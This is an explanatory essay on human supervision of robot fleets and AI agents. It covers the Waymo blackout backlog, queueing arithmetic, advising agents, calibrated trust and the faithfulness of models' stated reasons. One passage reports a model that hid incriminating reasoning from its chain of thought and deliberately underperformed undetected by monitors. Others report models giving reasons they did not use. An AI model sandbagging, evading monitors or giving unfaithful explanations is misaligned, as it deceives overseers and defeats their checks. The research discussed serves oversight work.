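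The ambulance set out at 17:14 and met a disabled Waymo car on the way, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 17:28 and 17:55. Between about 15:00 and 20:00, dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. People who needed a particular car moved had formed a second queue. But one Waymo car had blocked fire crews at the burning substation at about 14:20, long before the surge, so a backlog of requests doesn't explain every obstruction.

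At a regulator's hearing on 9 January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The company disclosed the number of stops three weeks later. At the city's hearing in March, it still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had for the size of its fleet, or when it would have more capacity.

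### How a short burst makes a long queue

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A control room with enough staff for an average day can still fail this way.

Suppose 600 robots each ask for help once an hour, and 12 operators can each answer one request a minute. The robots send 10 requests a minute, so the operators are busy 83 per cent of the time. Then a power cut makes every robot ask once every 15 minutes. At first, 40 requests arrive each minute, but the operators can answer only 12.

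Let Q be the number of robots waiting. If waiting robots send no new requests, the queue grows each minute by

(600 − Q)/15 − 12

Starting from an empty queue, the number waiting after *t* minutes is

Q = 420 × (1 − e^(−*t*/15))

After ten minutes, about 204 robots are waiting. If the robots then go back to asking once an hour, the 396 still working send 6.6 requests a minute, and the queue shrinks by 5.4 a minute at first. It shrinks more slowly as it gets shorter, because every robot that gets an answer starts working again and will eventually need more help. The queue takes about an hour to clear. A robot that joins the queue when it is longest waits 17 minutes.

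The burst raises the operators' busy time only from 83 to 84 per cent of the whole day, so a manager who checked the daily average would hardly notice it.

The same model gives a rough idea of how much some remedies would help:

| Change | Robots waiting at the peak | Time to clear the queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 60 minutes |
| The burst lasts 3 minutes instead of 10 | 76 | 30 minutes |
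| Robots ask every 30 minutes during the burst, instead of every 15 | 68 | 27 minutes |
| 24 operators instead of 12 | 117 | 8 minutes |
| Each answer settles four requests | 0 | No queue |

In this simple model, requests arrive in a steady flow and a waiting robot doesn't hold up the others. In San Francisco, some of the stopped cars blocked other Waymo cars, so a real queue could be worse.

### Ranking requests by consequence

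The operators can answer the most urgent requests first. In the model, this changes which robots wait, but the number waiting is still 204. If one request in ten is urgent, at most four urgent requests arrive each minute. One of the 12 operators becomes free about every five seconds, so robots with urgent requests get an answer almost at once. The last of the other robots waits about 18 minutes instead of 17.

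The best order for answering requests depends on how long each answer takes as well as how urgent it is. Suppose drone A needs a ten-second answer and drone B a one-minute answer, and each minute of delay does twice as much harm in B's case. If the operator answers B first, A waits a minute. If the operator answers A first, B waits only ten seconds, which does a third as much harm. When harm builds up steadily, the operator should divide each request's harm per minute of delay by the time it takes to answer, and start with the request that scores highest. A rover about to drive into a river needs an answer before either drone, because the harm happens all at once.

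Outdated or missing information can make the ranking wrong. C's map was outdated, so C would have ranked the bridge crossing as routine. Software in the van could have used B's report to rank it correctly. Low-ranked requests can also wait indefinitely unless their rank rises the longer they wait.

The order in which operators answer requests matters even more when robots block each other. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* points out that staff may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately. Smith also speculates that poor methods of ranking and assigning requests could have lengthened the delays. Waymo told the city's hearing that it had since created a triage-type system for operational problems.

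### Agents that advise the operator

Software can do the ranking and suggest what the operator should do next. *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues, 2017) describes an advising agent that acts as a "smart filter" between the robots' requests and the operator. For each possible action, the agent estimates how long the operator would take and how much the team would gain. It looks only a few steps ahead, because working out the best sequence for a whole mission would take far too long. The operator can ignore the advice.

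Rosenfeld and colleagues tested agents that advise operators in search and rescue and in warehouse work. The tests involved more than 150 operators and used both simulations and ten physical robots. They report that the agents significantly improved the teams' performance. In the warehouse, advice based on looking further ahead could work better, but technically minded operators followed the simpler advice significantly more often.

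A later agent drew on records of how people actually supervised drones. The 2017 agent had estimated the effects of an action by simulating robots that never broke down or needed help. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, instead recorded a small number of human missions and generated about 1,000 varied copies of them to train the agent. In their experiment, each operator searched a simulated town with six drones, sometimes with the agent's three best suggestions on screen and sometimes without:

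| Measure | Result with the agent |
|---|---|
| Targets found | 20 per cent more |
| Area searched | 26.2 per cent more |
| Workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire | 57.5, compared with 58.9 without it |
| Drones that people thought they could manage | 7.5, compared with 6.8 without it |

The evidence for the larger search area is strong, but the increase in targets was only just significant on a one-tailed test, which can detect only improvement. The difference in workload was not significant. Operators also changed the drones' search settings three times as often with the agent, 6.75 times per mission on average, so part of the benefit may have come from better settings rather than from answering alerts in a better order.

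In a preliminary test, Barr and colleagues put the drones' alerts and the agent's advice in separate tabs. Operators felt pressed to answer the drones and often missed the advice, so the researchers put both in one list, in different colours.

### One answer for many robots

When many robots ask about the same thing, the operator can answer them all at once. In the flood, one entry marking the bridge as closed could settle the question for every robot that receives it. In the model, if each answer settles four requests, 12 operators can handle 48 requests a minute and the queue disappears.

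Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and give cars there more information about the power cut, which should reduce requests about dark signals. But a rule to treat every dark signal as a four-way stop would be wrong at some junctions in San Francisco, where police directed traffic by hand.

A mistaken answer also reaches every robot at once. If the operator marks the railway crossing as safe and the map shows it in the wrong place, one click could send the whole team to the wrong spot. The software has to group requests by the information the robots need and leave out any robot whose sensor data contradicts the answer. Checking a few robots before sending the answer to all of them would catch some errors but cause a short delay.

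### When no answer comes

A robot also needs a set response for when nobody replies. Waymo's cars were designed to wait, and some waited at dark junctions. Stopping keeps a car from driving into a collision but can put other people at risk. Stopped cars held up firefighters as well as the ambulance, and delayed one city transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

Smith has argued for a minimum standard for what counts as a "minimal risk condition", the engineering term for the state a self-driving vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. In his view, a car that pauses in a moving lane where a human driver wouldn't has arguably not reached one. The right default depends on where the robot is and what it is doing:

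| Robot in the flood | Default if no answer comes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C is on dry ground beside the river | Stay there | Entering the water could destroy it |
| C is on the railway line | Drive clear of the track, then wait | It could be hit by a train or block the ambulance |
| A is circling over a possible person | Save the picture and position, then continue the search | Other people may be waiting, and A's battery is running down |
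| B is leading the ambulance | Tell the driver that the route is unconfirmed | The driver can choose another road |

Each default needs a time limit. The drones in the experiment by Barr and colleagues had two defaults. When a drone was fairly confident that it had found a person, it stopped and waited for the operator. When it was less confident, it sent a temporary alert and searched around the spot on its own. If it didn't become more confident, it dismissed the detection and moved on. The second default saved the operator from looking at every doubtful picture, but it could also leave a real person behind. Keeping a list of dismissed detections would let someone check them later.

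### Asking less often

Waymo introduced its confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and now says it is refining them to match its larger fleet. If each car sends requests as often as before, the number of requests grows in proportion to the fleet. In the model, halving how often robots send requests during the burst cuts the number waiting by two thirds, from 204 to 68, because the 12 operators can answer most of the remaining requests as they arrive.

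Some of the questions that engineers remove would have prevented mistakes, but asking too often also causes mistakes because the operator has less time for each question. Barr and colleagues simulated eight operators' missions, based on the operators' speed and accuracy. In five of the eight, operators found the most targets when drones needed more confidence before raising an alert. In the other three, leaving the settings alone was best, and asking more often was never best. Because these were simulations, they don't show which setting would be best in a real flood.

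### One supervisor underground

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge forced teams to make their robots less dependent on people. In the early rounds, robots had an hour to search an unknown underground course for objects such as dummy survivors, and only one supervisor could see their data and give them orders (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021, *NeBula*). Radio usually worked only near the entrance. Robots from Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, therefore explored on their own and came back into range to report, so a returning robot could deliver many findings at once.

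CoSTAR gave its supervisor a software assistant called Copilot. Preparing and launching four robots involved about 60 tasks, and Copilot scheduled them, carried out many of them and checked the results. If a task failed, Copilot retried it several times before involving the supervisor. It still needed the supervisor's decision before sending a robot into the course. In *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*, Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022) report that an earlier version saved the supervisor from remembering tasks but required more interaction with the software. They automated more of the work in the later version to reduce the workload rather than shift it.

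The supervisor monitored each robot through a status card. Every robot had more than 30 sensors and status readings, and the card condensed the most important ones into a coloured label with a short description. The label flashed red if the robot fell over, ran low on battery or needed help. The supervisor could click the card to jump to that robot on the map. Copilot's tasks for the robot appeared beside the card.

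In one run of the final event, the team sent in six robots in five minutes and 31 seconds. In an earlier round without Copilot, each robot had taken more than five and a half minutes on average. By the final, the team had redesigned the rest of its interface and practised more, so the speedup was not all due to Copilot. The courses also differed, and Kaufmann and colleagues did not measure the supervisor's workload. The team tested up to 11 robots at once but preferred six in the competition, partly because the radio network could not carry more data.

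The new interface also made it faster to check whether a robot had found one of the objects. Each check had taken about 90 seconds, and the team redesigned the process with a target of 15 seconds. The team then let the robots report less certain finds, so the supervisor could check nearly six times as many in the same total time. This may have helped the search, but it did not reduce the supervisor's checking workload.

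### More staff, or fewer robots

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. This figure doesn't show how many were available to San Francisco during the blackout. The assistants also have different jobs. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half were in the Philippines, while the team that deals with collisions, police and towing was in the United States. So the total overstates how many people could confirm dark traffic signals or answer a call from the police.

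In the model, doubling the staff to 24 cuts the time to clear the queue from an hour to eight minutes, because the operators have much more spare time once the burst is over. But on an ordinary day they would be busy only 42 per cent of the time. A company could keep some staff on call instead, but a ten-minute burst might be over before they logged in.

Taking robots out of service reduces requests without adding staff. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so that staff can respond sooner. If such an alert shortened the burst in the model to three minutes, 76 robots would be waiting at the peak instead of 204.

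Suspending a service doesn't free cars that are already stuck. Reports about driverless cars in San Francisco peaked between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended its service. Robots also need somewhere to go. Waymo had started calling cars back at about 15:00 because its own facilities had lost power. A flood team would have the same problem if every drone returned to the van for a battery at once.

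### More autonomy under load

Software could also give the robots more authority when the operator is busy, and take it back when the load falls. It would need a measure of load, a rule for when to switch, and a list of decisions that the robots can take over. If B normally asks before changing its search pattern, it could make the change itself while the operator is busy and report it later. In Miller's levels of authority, B would move from waiting for approval to acting and then informing the operator. C would still have to ask before crossing the river.

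The number of waiting requests is easy to measure, but it shows a problem only after a queue has formed. Sensors worn by the operator might show rising workload sooner. Kaufmann and colleagues want Copilot to use such readings when it plans tasks, but they had not built this by 2022. The agent designed by Barr and colleagues already adapts to the operator to some extent, by estimating how long the operator takes over each kind of task and using this to choose its advice. It doesn't give the drones more authority, though, so the experiment is only indirect evidence for doing so.

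Workload readings can also be misleading. If the robots in the OFFSET exercise had gained authority whenever the commander's workload score crossed a threshold, they might have gained it just because important visitors were watching. Two thresholds would at least prevent control from constantly switching between the robots and the commander. For example, the robots could take over when ten requests are waiting and hand back control only when two or fewer remain.

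A more serious difficulty is that robots often ask for help because they have met something unusual. A blackout or a flood both raises the number of requests and makes the robots' own decisions less reliable. It is therefore safest to give the robots extra authority over decisions that the operator can reverse, such as the order in which to search streets. The display must also show which decisions the robots have taken over. Otherwise the operator may wait for a question that C's software has already answered.

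### When the operator has had too little to do

If the software takes over too much for too long, the operator can lose track of the mission. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Suppose the robots have made every decision for 40 minutes, and C then requests permission to cross a flooded street. The operator no longer remembers which roads B has checked or why A has moved to the other bank. If catching up takes 15 seconds per robot, the operator needs 45 seconds before making a decision, which is too long if C reaches the water in 30.

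An operator who answers at once may do worse because their picture of the town is 40 minutes old. Long periods without practice can also make the operator slower at finding the right controls. Idle operators missed problems in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, which is some evidence that people lose track, but the sessions were too short to show how well operators take over after a long rest.

C could ask earlier, while the operator still has time to catch up, and start with what has changed: "B reported this street flooded at 15:20. The route to the north is dry." The software could also hand robots back to the operator one at a time. In quiet periods, it could leave the operator some real decisions, such as which streets to search next, even if it could make them itself. This slows the team a little, so it is best to choose decisions that can wait.

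Operators need to practice separately for rare emergencies, because they won't encounter them during quiet periods. After the blackout, San Francisco's agencies asked the state to require driverless-taxi companies to write emergency plans and test them in joint exercises with cities. A flood team could practice with a simulator that closes a bridge, cuts the radio and makes all three robots ask for help within a minute.

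## Deciding how far to rely on what the robots say

An operator can get an answer in time and still be wrong to act on it. Suppose robot C turns north during the flood search. The operator asks why, and C replies, "The road bridge is closed, so I am using the railway crossing." An ambulance driver wants to follow the same route, so the operator has to decide how much of C's answer to pass on.

### Three ways an answer can mislead

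A robot can faithfully report a false belief, as C did when it said that the bridge was open. Asking C more questions wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because every answer would have come from the same outdated map.

The reason a robot gives can also differ from what caused its action. Suppose C runs on a learned policy and turns north because its training routes mostly followed wide roads. A language model attached to C then produces the sentence about the closed bridge, which is a sensible reason to turn north. The answer would pass a fact check, since B's camera would confirm that the bridge is closed. But C may still drive onto the bridge if the widest road back to the van crosses it.

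Finally, the operator can misread a correct answer, for example by assuming that a warning marked "sent" has been received. Similarly, "search complete" may mean only that A has flown along every street, even if half its pictures are blurred. Clearer wording would prevent both misreadings, but a better camera or a more faithful explanation would not.

Researchers who study language models similarly separate mistaken reasoning from invented reasons. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for written reasoning, counts flawed reasoning as faithful if the model used it, and as unfaithful if the model settled on an answer before writing a justification. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) names two failures to avoid: giving reasons the model did not use, and leaving out reasons it did. Omissions are harder for an operator to notice because nothing in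 the answer looks wrong.

### How the sources of answers compare

A BDI agent's trace, which follows an action back to the stored goals and beliefs behind it, is the best evidence of why the program chose that action. But the trace goes back only as far as the beliefs, which other software has derived from camera images. If mud on C's lens makes a flooded street look dry, C stores "street dry", and the trace correctly shows that C took the street because of that belief. Engineers can let the operator check the image too by storing it and its time with each belief. A language model that rewords the log can add or drop a reason, as it can with read-backs of orders.

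A summary of a learned policy is an approximation. Suppose a summary correctly predicts C's next move 95 times out of 100. It describes C's habits well, but operators mostly ask about moves that surprise them, and those are likely to be among the five it gets wrong.

A language model's stated reasons may come from the same network that chose the action, or from a separate one that receives only the result. Either way, the operator has no record to compare them with, and can find out whether they are the real reasons only by testing them.

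### Testing a language model's reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One common test of whether a chain of thought is faithful is to hide a hint in the question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint influenced the answer, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yanda Chen and colleagues that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time.

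That figure doesn't mean that four out of five explanations are false. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right. In other cases it can be "performative", with the model writing on long after it has settled on its answer. A hint gives the answer away, so the model needs little reasoning, but it may need its written steps to find a good way for three robots to share two batteries. The survey of earlier tests in *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training, although this result came from a single type of hint. It also describes models that appear faithful but are hard to monitor because they omit important factors.

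*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test that suits robots better. Researchers change the factor that the model called decisive and see whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. For C, an engineer would mark the bridge as open in a simulator and rerun the choice. If C still turns north, the closed bridge may not have been the reason, or it may have been one of two sufficient reasons. For instance, the northern route might be faster anyway, so the engineer would have to vary that as well.

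Newer models may be harder to check by reading their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

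Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly, alarmed several safety researchers. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models do most of their reasoning without writing it down. An operator would then have even less of that reasoning to read.

### Stated reasons in robots

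The findings about hints and monitoring come from software that answers questions or carries out tasks on a computer. The most direct evidence on robots concerns driving. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied models that look at a road scene, write a short explanation and then produce a path for the car. Each explanation had a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, such as "yield".

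An explanation counted as fully consistent only if it passed five checks. The description had to match the scene, the justification had to follow from the description, the manoeuvre had to follow from the justification, and the path had to fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 25 to 61 per cent of explanations passed all five, depending on the model's training. A model rewarded for consistency scored highest, but its paths were slightly less accurate than those of a model rewarded only for accuracy.

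The separate checks are more worrying for an operator than the total. The named manoeuvre followed from the justification at least 95 per cent of the time in every model, but the path fitted the justification only 38 to 71 per cent of the time. An operator who reads only the text would find it convincing even when the path doesn't match it, so an interface should draw the planned path next to the reason.

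Foutter and colleagues then used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists to 66 scenes. Across the four models they tested, both the explanation and the path responded properly to the hazard in 4.5 to 7.6 per cent of scenes. One model's explanation called for slowing down while its path sped up. The model trained for consistency did best, but the range is only from about three scenes to five, too small a difference to rank the models. The scores may be low partly because none of the models had seen these artificial images in training.

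Another language model, Gemini, judged the consistency of the explanations. In a separate sample of 100, it agreed with the majority of human judges on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the check. The researchers used recorded scenes, so a model's mistakes could not affect what happened next. They also acknowledge that an explanation can pass every check even if the model computed its path some other way. The results are good evidence that driving models' stated reasons often don't match their planned movements, but they don't give a mismatch rate that an operator could apply to a search drone.

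*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much written reasoning influences robot models' actions in simulated tasks by cutting the reasoning short after each step, making the model act at once, and comparing that action with the one it chooses after the full reasoning. If the action hardly changes, the remaining steps had little influence on it. The reasoning generally had less influence in a version where the robot kept acting while new reasoning was still being generated, probably because the actions and the reasoning were out of sync. An operator supervising such a robot may therefore see a reason on the screen that belongs to an earlier movement.

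*Do What You Say* (2025) describes a check that compares a robot's written plan with the outcome of its actions while the robot works. The check could detect that C had announced a stop and kept driving, but not that C had turned north for a reason other than the one it gave, because the action would match the plan.

### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a robot only as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Drone B might be right about water 99 times out of 100 but often mistake chimneys for people. A calibrated operator would accept its reports of flooding but check its pictures when it reports people.

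Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, use Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Over-reliance means accepting answers that the operator should have checked or rejected, which Parasuraman and Riley called "misuse" in 1997. Under-reliance, or "disuse", means rejecting or rechecking answers that were good enough to act on. This adds work and leaves less attention for the answers that do need checking.

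#### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Suppose the robots send 200 reports during a shift, and 20 of them are wrong. The operator accepts 178 of the correct reports and 12 of the wrong ones. On a busier shift with the same number of errors, the operator accepts 198 reports, 18 of them wrong:

| | Ordinary shift | Overloaded shift |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports accepted, out of 180 | 178 | 180 |
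| Wrong reports accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 18 |
| All reports accepted | 95% | 99% |
| Right decisions about reports | 93% | 91% |
| Errors that got through | 60% | 90% |

The operator accepted 95 per cent of the reports, including most of the wrong ones. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate might think the team was working well. The operator's overall accuracy is hardly more informative. It falls by only two percentage points under overload, because most reports are correct and accepting them is easy.

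An operator's acceptance rate can exactly match the robots' reliability even if the operator misses most of their errors. If 20 of 200 reports are wrong, an operator who rejects 20 at random will accept 90 per cent of the reports, including, on average, 18 of the 20 errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), an experiment in which 70 per cent of an AI system's answers were correct, therefore measured people's accuracy on the wrong answers separately. People with automated help in finding the supporting information judged answers faster and reported less workload than people who had only the source document. Those are benefits, but measuring only speed and workload wouldn't show whether operators were catching errors.

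#### What else changes trust

People's trust depends on more than reliability. In *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*, people trusted a predictable agent more than an equally reliable but less predictable one. *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* found that people had less trust in agents they interacted with less often, even though all the agents were equally trustworthy. An operator might therefore trust C less than A just because C spends more time out of radio contact.

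In *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024), people who searched alongside robots rated their trust at 81.1 per cent with full communications. When communications were interrupted, ratings fell from 73.3 per cent before the search to 60.5 per cent after it, though this fall was not statistically significant on its own. Some loss of trust would be reasonable after an interruption, because a robot may have missed updates. Missed updates are a reason to doubt what C believes about the bridge, but not what its own camera shows of the street in front of it.

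How the robot earned the operator's trust also matters. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* cites an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, whereas trust based on transparency led to more correct rejections. The second result fits the convoy experiments, in which being given reasons helped people reject bad suggestions.

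### Checking robots under a heavy workload

Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, asked 96 people to monitor several automated displays at once. The displays were right 70, 85 or 95 per cent of the time, and everyone did the task under both low and high workload. People detected fewer failures when the workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses, where it failed to flag something, about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

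An operator who checks only the reports that robots send can catch false alarms but not misses. If A mistakes a chimney for a person, the operator can open the picture and reject the report. If A flies past a real person without noticing, it sends no report, so the operator would have to search the video without any prompt to find the mistake.

Eye tracking showed that people divided their attention about equally between the displays, and they caught failures about equally well on each. Calibrated operators would probably have watched the least reliable display more closely. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also found that complacency appears when people have several tasks and manual work competes with the automation for their attention. The flood operator was in that position while correcting C's map, so an interface that shows fewer unverified claims at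 such times may help more than a reminder to be careful.

### When one robot is wrong, do people distrust the others?

People show system-wide trust when a failure in one part of a system changes their trust in the other parts, and component-specific trust when they judge each part separately. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) describes a study in which participants supervised four drones that identified targets as friendly or hostile. When one drone was inaccurate and participants received information about its performance, they rated the other three as less trustworthy, although those three were always correct. They also spent more time verifying images but made less accurate decisions.

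Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, found a similar pattern when people monitored two drones and a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, people trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* found the effect among airline passengers too. A fault in the oxygen masks lowered their trust in the plane's other automated devices, in most cases by nearly as much as their trust in the masks.

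#### Contrary findings

Experienced pilots behaved differently in an experiment by Lyons and colleagues, which Dolan (2024) describes in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. In a realistic cockpit simulator, 13 fighter pilots each monitored four drones in six scenarios, and in four of those one drone made an error. Mator and Piper give the example of a drone that fell behind the formation and then corrected itself. The faulty drone increased the pilots' workload, but their trust in the other drones did not fall significantly. With so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and Lyons wants to see the result repeated elsewhere.

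Trust in the reliable parts can even rise. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, asked 82 students to use a simulated smart home that adjusted the lights in four rooms. Either one voice assistant spoke for all the rooms, or each room had its own. Everything worked perfectly at first, and then the living-room control began to fail 40 per cent of the time. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

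| Room | One voice | Four voices |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 to 21 | 45 to 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 to 68 | 46 to 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 to 65 | 45 to 43 |
| Dining room | 46 to 63 | 44 to 41 |

With one voice, people trusted the other rooms more after the living room failed, perhaps because those rooms looked good by comparison. Trust in the other rooms did not change significantly when there were four voices. Giving each robot its own voice might therefore help operators judge it separately, but the number of voices did not significantly affect how often people used each control. The students also had no time pressure and little at stake. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people with less freedom to choose how they work may be more likely to treat all the parts as one system. If so, an overloaded operator would find it harder to judge each robot separately. Making drones look different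 didn't help in an earlier experiment they describe.

#### When distrusting the whole team makes sense

In these experiments, the researchers decided that the faults were independent, so losing trust in the other units was a mistake. In the flood, whether C's error should reduce trust in A and B depends on its cause. Mud on C's lens is no reason to doubt the others. If the error came from a map that all three robots loaded that morning, the operator should doubt what they all believe about roads, but can still trust their cameras. A display that gave the source of the error, such as "C's bridge entry came from the shared morning map", would let the operator decide which robots and beliefs to doubt.

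### A procedure for checking answers

#### Compare the answer with another sensor

The operator should first check the claim that would do the most harm if false, against data the robot didn't use. To check "the railway crossing is dry", the operator could use a picture from B, a water gauge or a call to someone nearby. Looking at C's map again wouldn't test the claim if C took its answer from that map.

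#### Ask two robots, and ask where they got it

Suppose robots A and C are each wrong about one road in ten. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong about a given road only 1 per cent of the time. But if a shared map causes half of each robot's errors, they will both be wrong about 5 per cent of the time. The operator therefore has to ask each robot for its source as well as its answer.

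Robots can also pass errors to one another. Jia (2021), in a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how information from faulty robots can send a whole swarm in the wrong direction or break it apart. Jia proposes that an operator signal a loss of trust to the swarm. Software can make some of these judgements itself. *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed* (2025) describes drones that estimate how trustworthy their teammates are and prioritise data from the reliable ones. This would leave the operator fewer conflicts to settle, but if most of the drones share an error, the software might distrust the one that is right.

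#### Plant known faults and count the catches

The first two checks test the robots' answers. To measure how well operators catch errors, testers can plant known faults in a simulator and count how many the operators miss. The faults should cover all three ways a report can mislead, for example with a wrong map entry, a reason that doesn't fit the drawn route, and a "sent" message that is easy to mistake for "received". The test must also include correct reports, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every fault.

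A perfect score leaves more doubt than one might expect. If an operator misses a fraction *p* of faults, the chance of catching 60 in a row is

(1 − *p*)^60

If the operator's true miss rate were 5 per cent, the probability of catching all 60 faults would still be about 0.05. Catching all 60 therefore shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the true miss rate is no higher than about 5 per cent. To bring that limit down to 1 per cent, the operator would have to catch about 300 in a row. Twenty faults are too few for a precise estimate. If the operator missed 12 of them, as on the ordinary shift, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

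These limits apply only to faults and conditions like those in the test. Sixty catches on a quiet afternoon don't show how well the same operator would do with ten requests waiting, so the team needs to count catches separately when the operator is busy. Planted faults should also be about as rare as real ones, since people who expect an error every few minutes will look harder. Testing with such rare faults is slow, and a small team may need months to collect enough cases.

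### Responsibility without time to check

Suppose the 200 reports arrive within an hour, and checking one properly takes 30 seconds. Checking them all would take 100 minutes, so an operator who did nothing else could check only 120 in the hour. If they chose these at random, an average of eight of the 20 errors would go through unchecked, though the log might still list them as "approved by operator".

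It would be unfair to blame the operator for those eight errors on the basis of that entry alone. People are usually to blame for failing to do something only if they could have done it, and even a careful operator can't do 100 minutes of checking in an hour. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which concerns researchers who work with AI, argues similarly that when output exceeds people's capacity to evaluate it, the outcome depends on how the partnership allocates responsibility and organises the checking, and doesn't show that the individual is inadequate. For a robot team, those decisions belong to whoever sets the number of robots, the staffing and the approval rules. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, no single Waymo assistant could have cleared the backlog by being more careful.

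One argument for holding operators responsible anyway is that it makes them check. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) offers some evidence for this. People who felt accountable for AI-generated work described verifying and justifying it more thoroughly, and one participant read the results line by line and had to work harder than before. But a software engineer can often deliver a day late. If the flood operator spends longer on each report, A waits longer over the roof, so the extra care for one person delays help for another.

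Designers can also overestimate how much time an operator will have to diagnose a fault, because the same fault may create other work. Boeing expected pilots of its 737 MAX to recognise a failure of the automatic trim system MCAS and follow an existing checklist. But the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off other alarms, which the pilots had to make sense of at the same time. A rescue team that relies on the operator to catch C's errors should therefore test whether the operator can do so in the conditions that cause them, such as a flood that has also cut the radio.

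Lack of time doesn't excuse everything. An operator who agreed to supervise six more drones for convenience, ignored a clear alarm or approved a crossing without looking when there was time to look is still responsible for that choice. An overloaded operator can usually still halt a robot, ask for help or report that the checks aren't getting done. To judge such cases fairly, investigators would need a record of how many requests were waiting, what evidence was on the screen and how long the operator had to decide.

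The interface should also let the operator pass on a report without vouching for it. If "approve" and "reject" are the only buttons, an operator with four seconds to spare has to claim to have checked a report they haven't. With a third button, "not checked", the operator could still send the report and warn the ambulance driver to look at the railway crossing before driving onto it.
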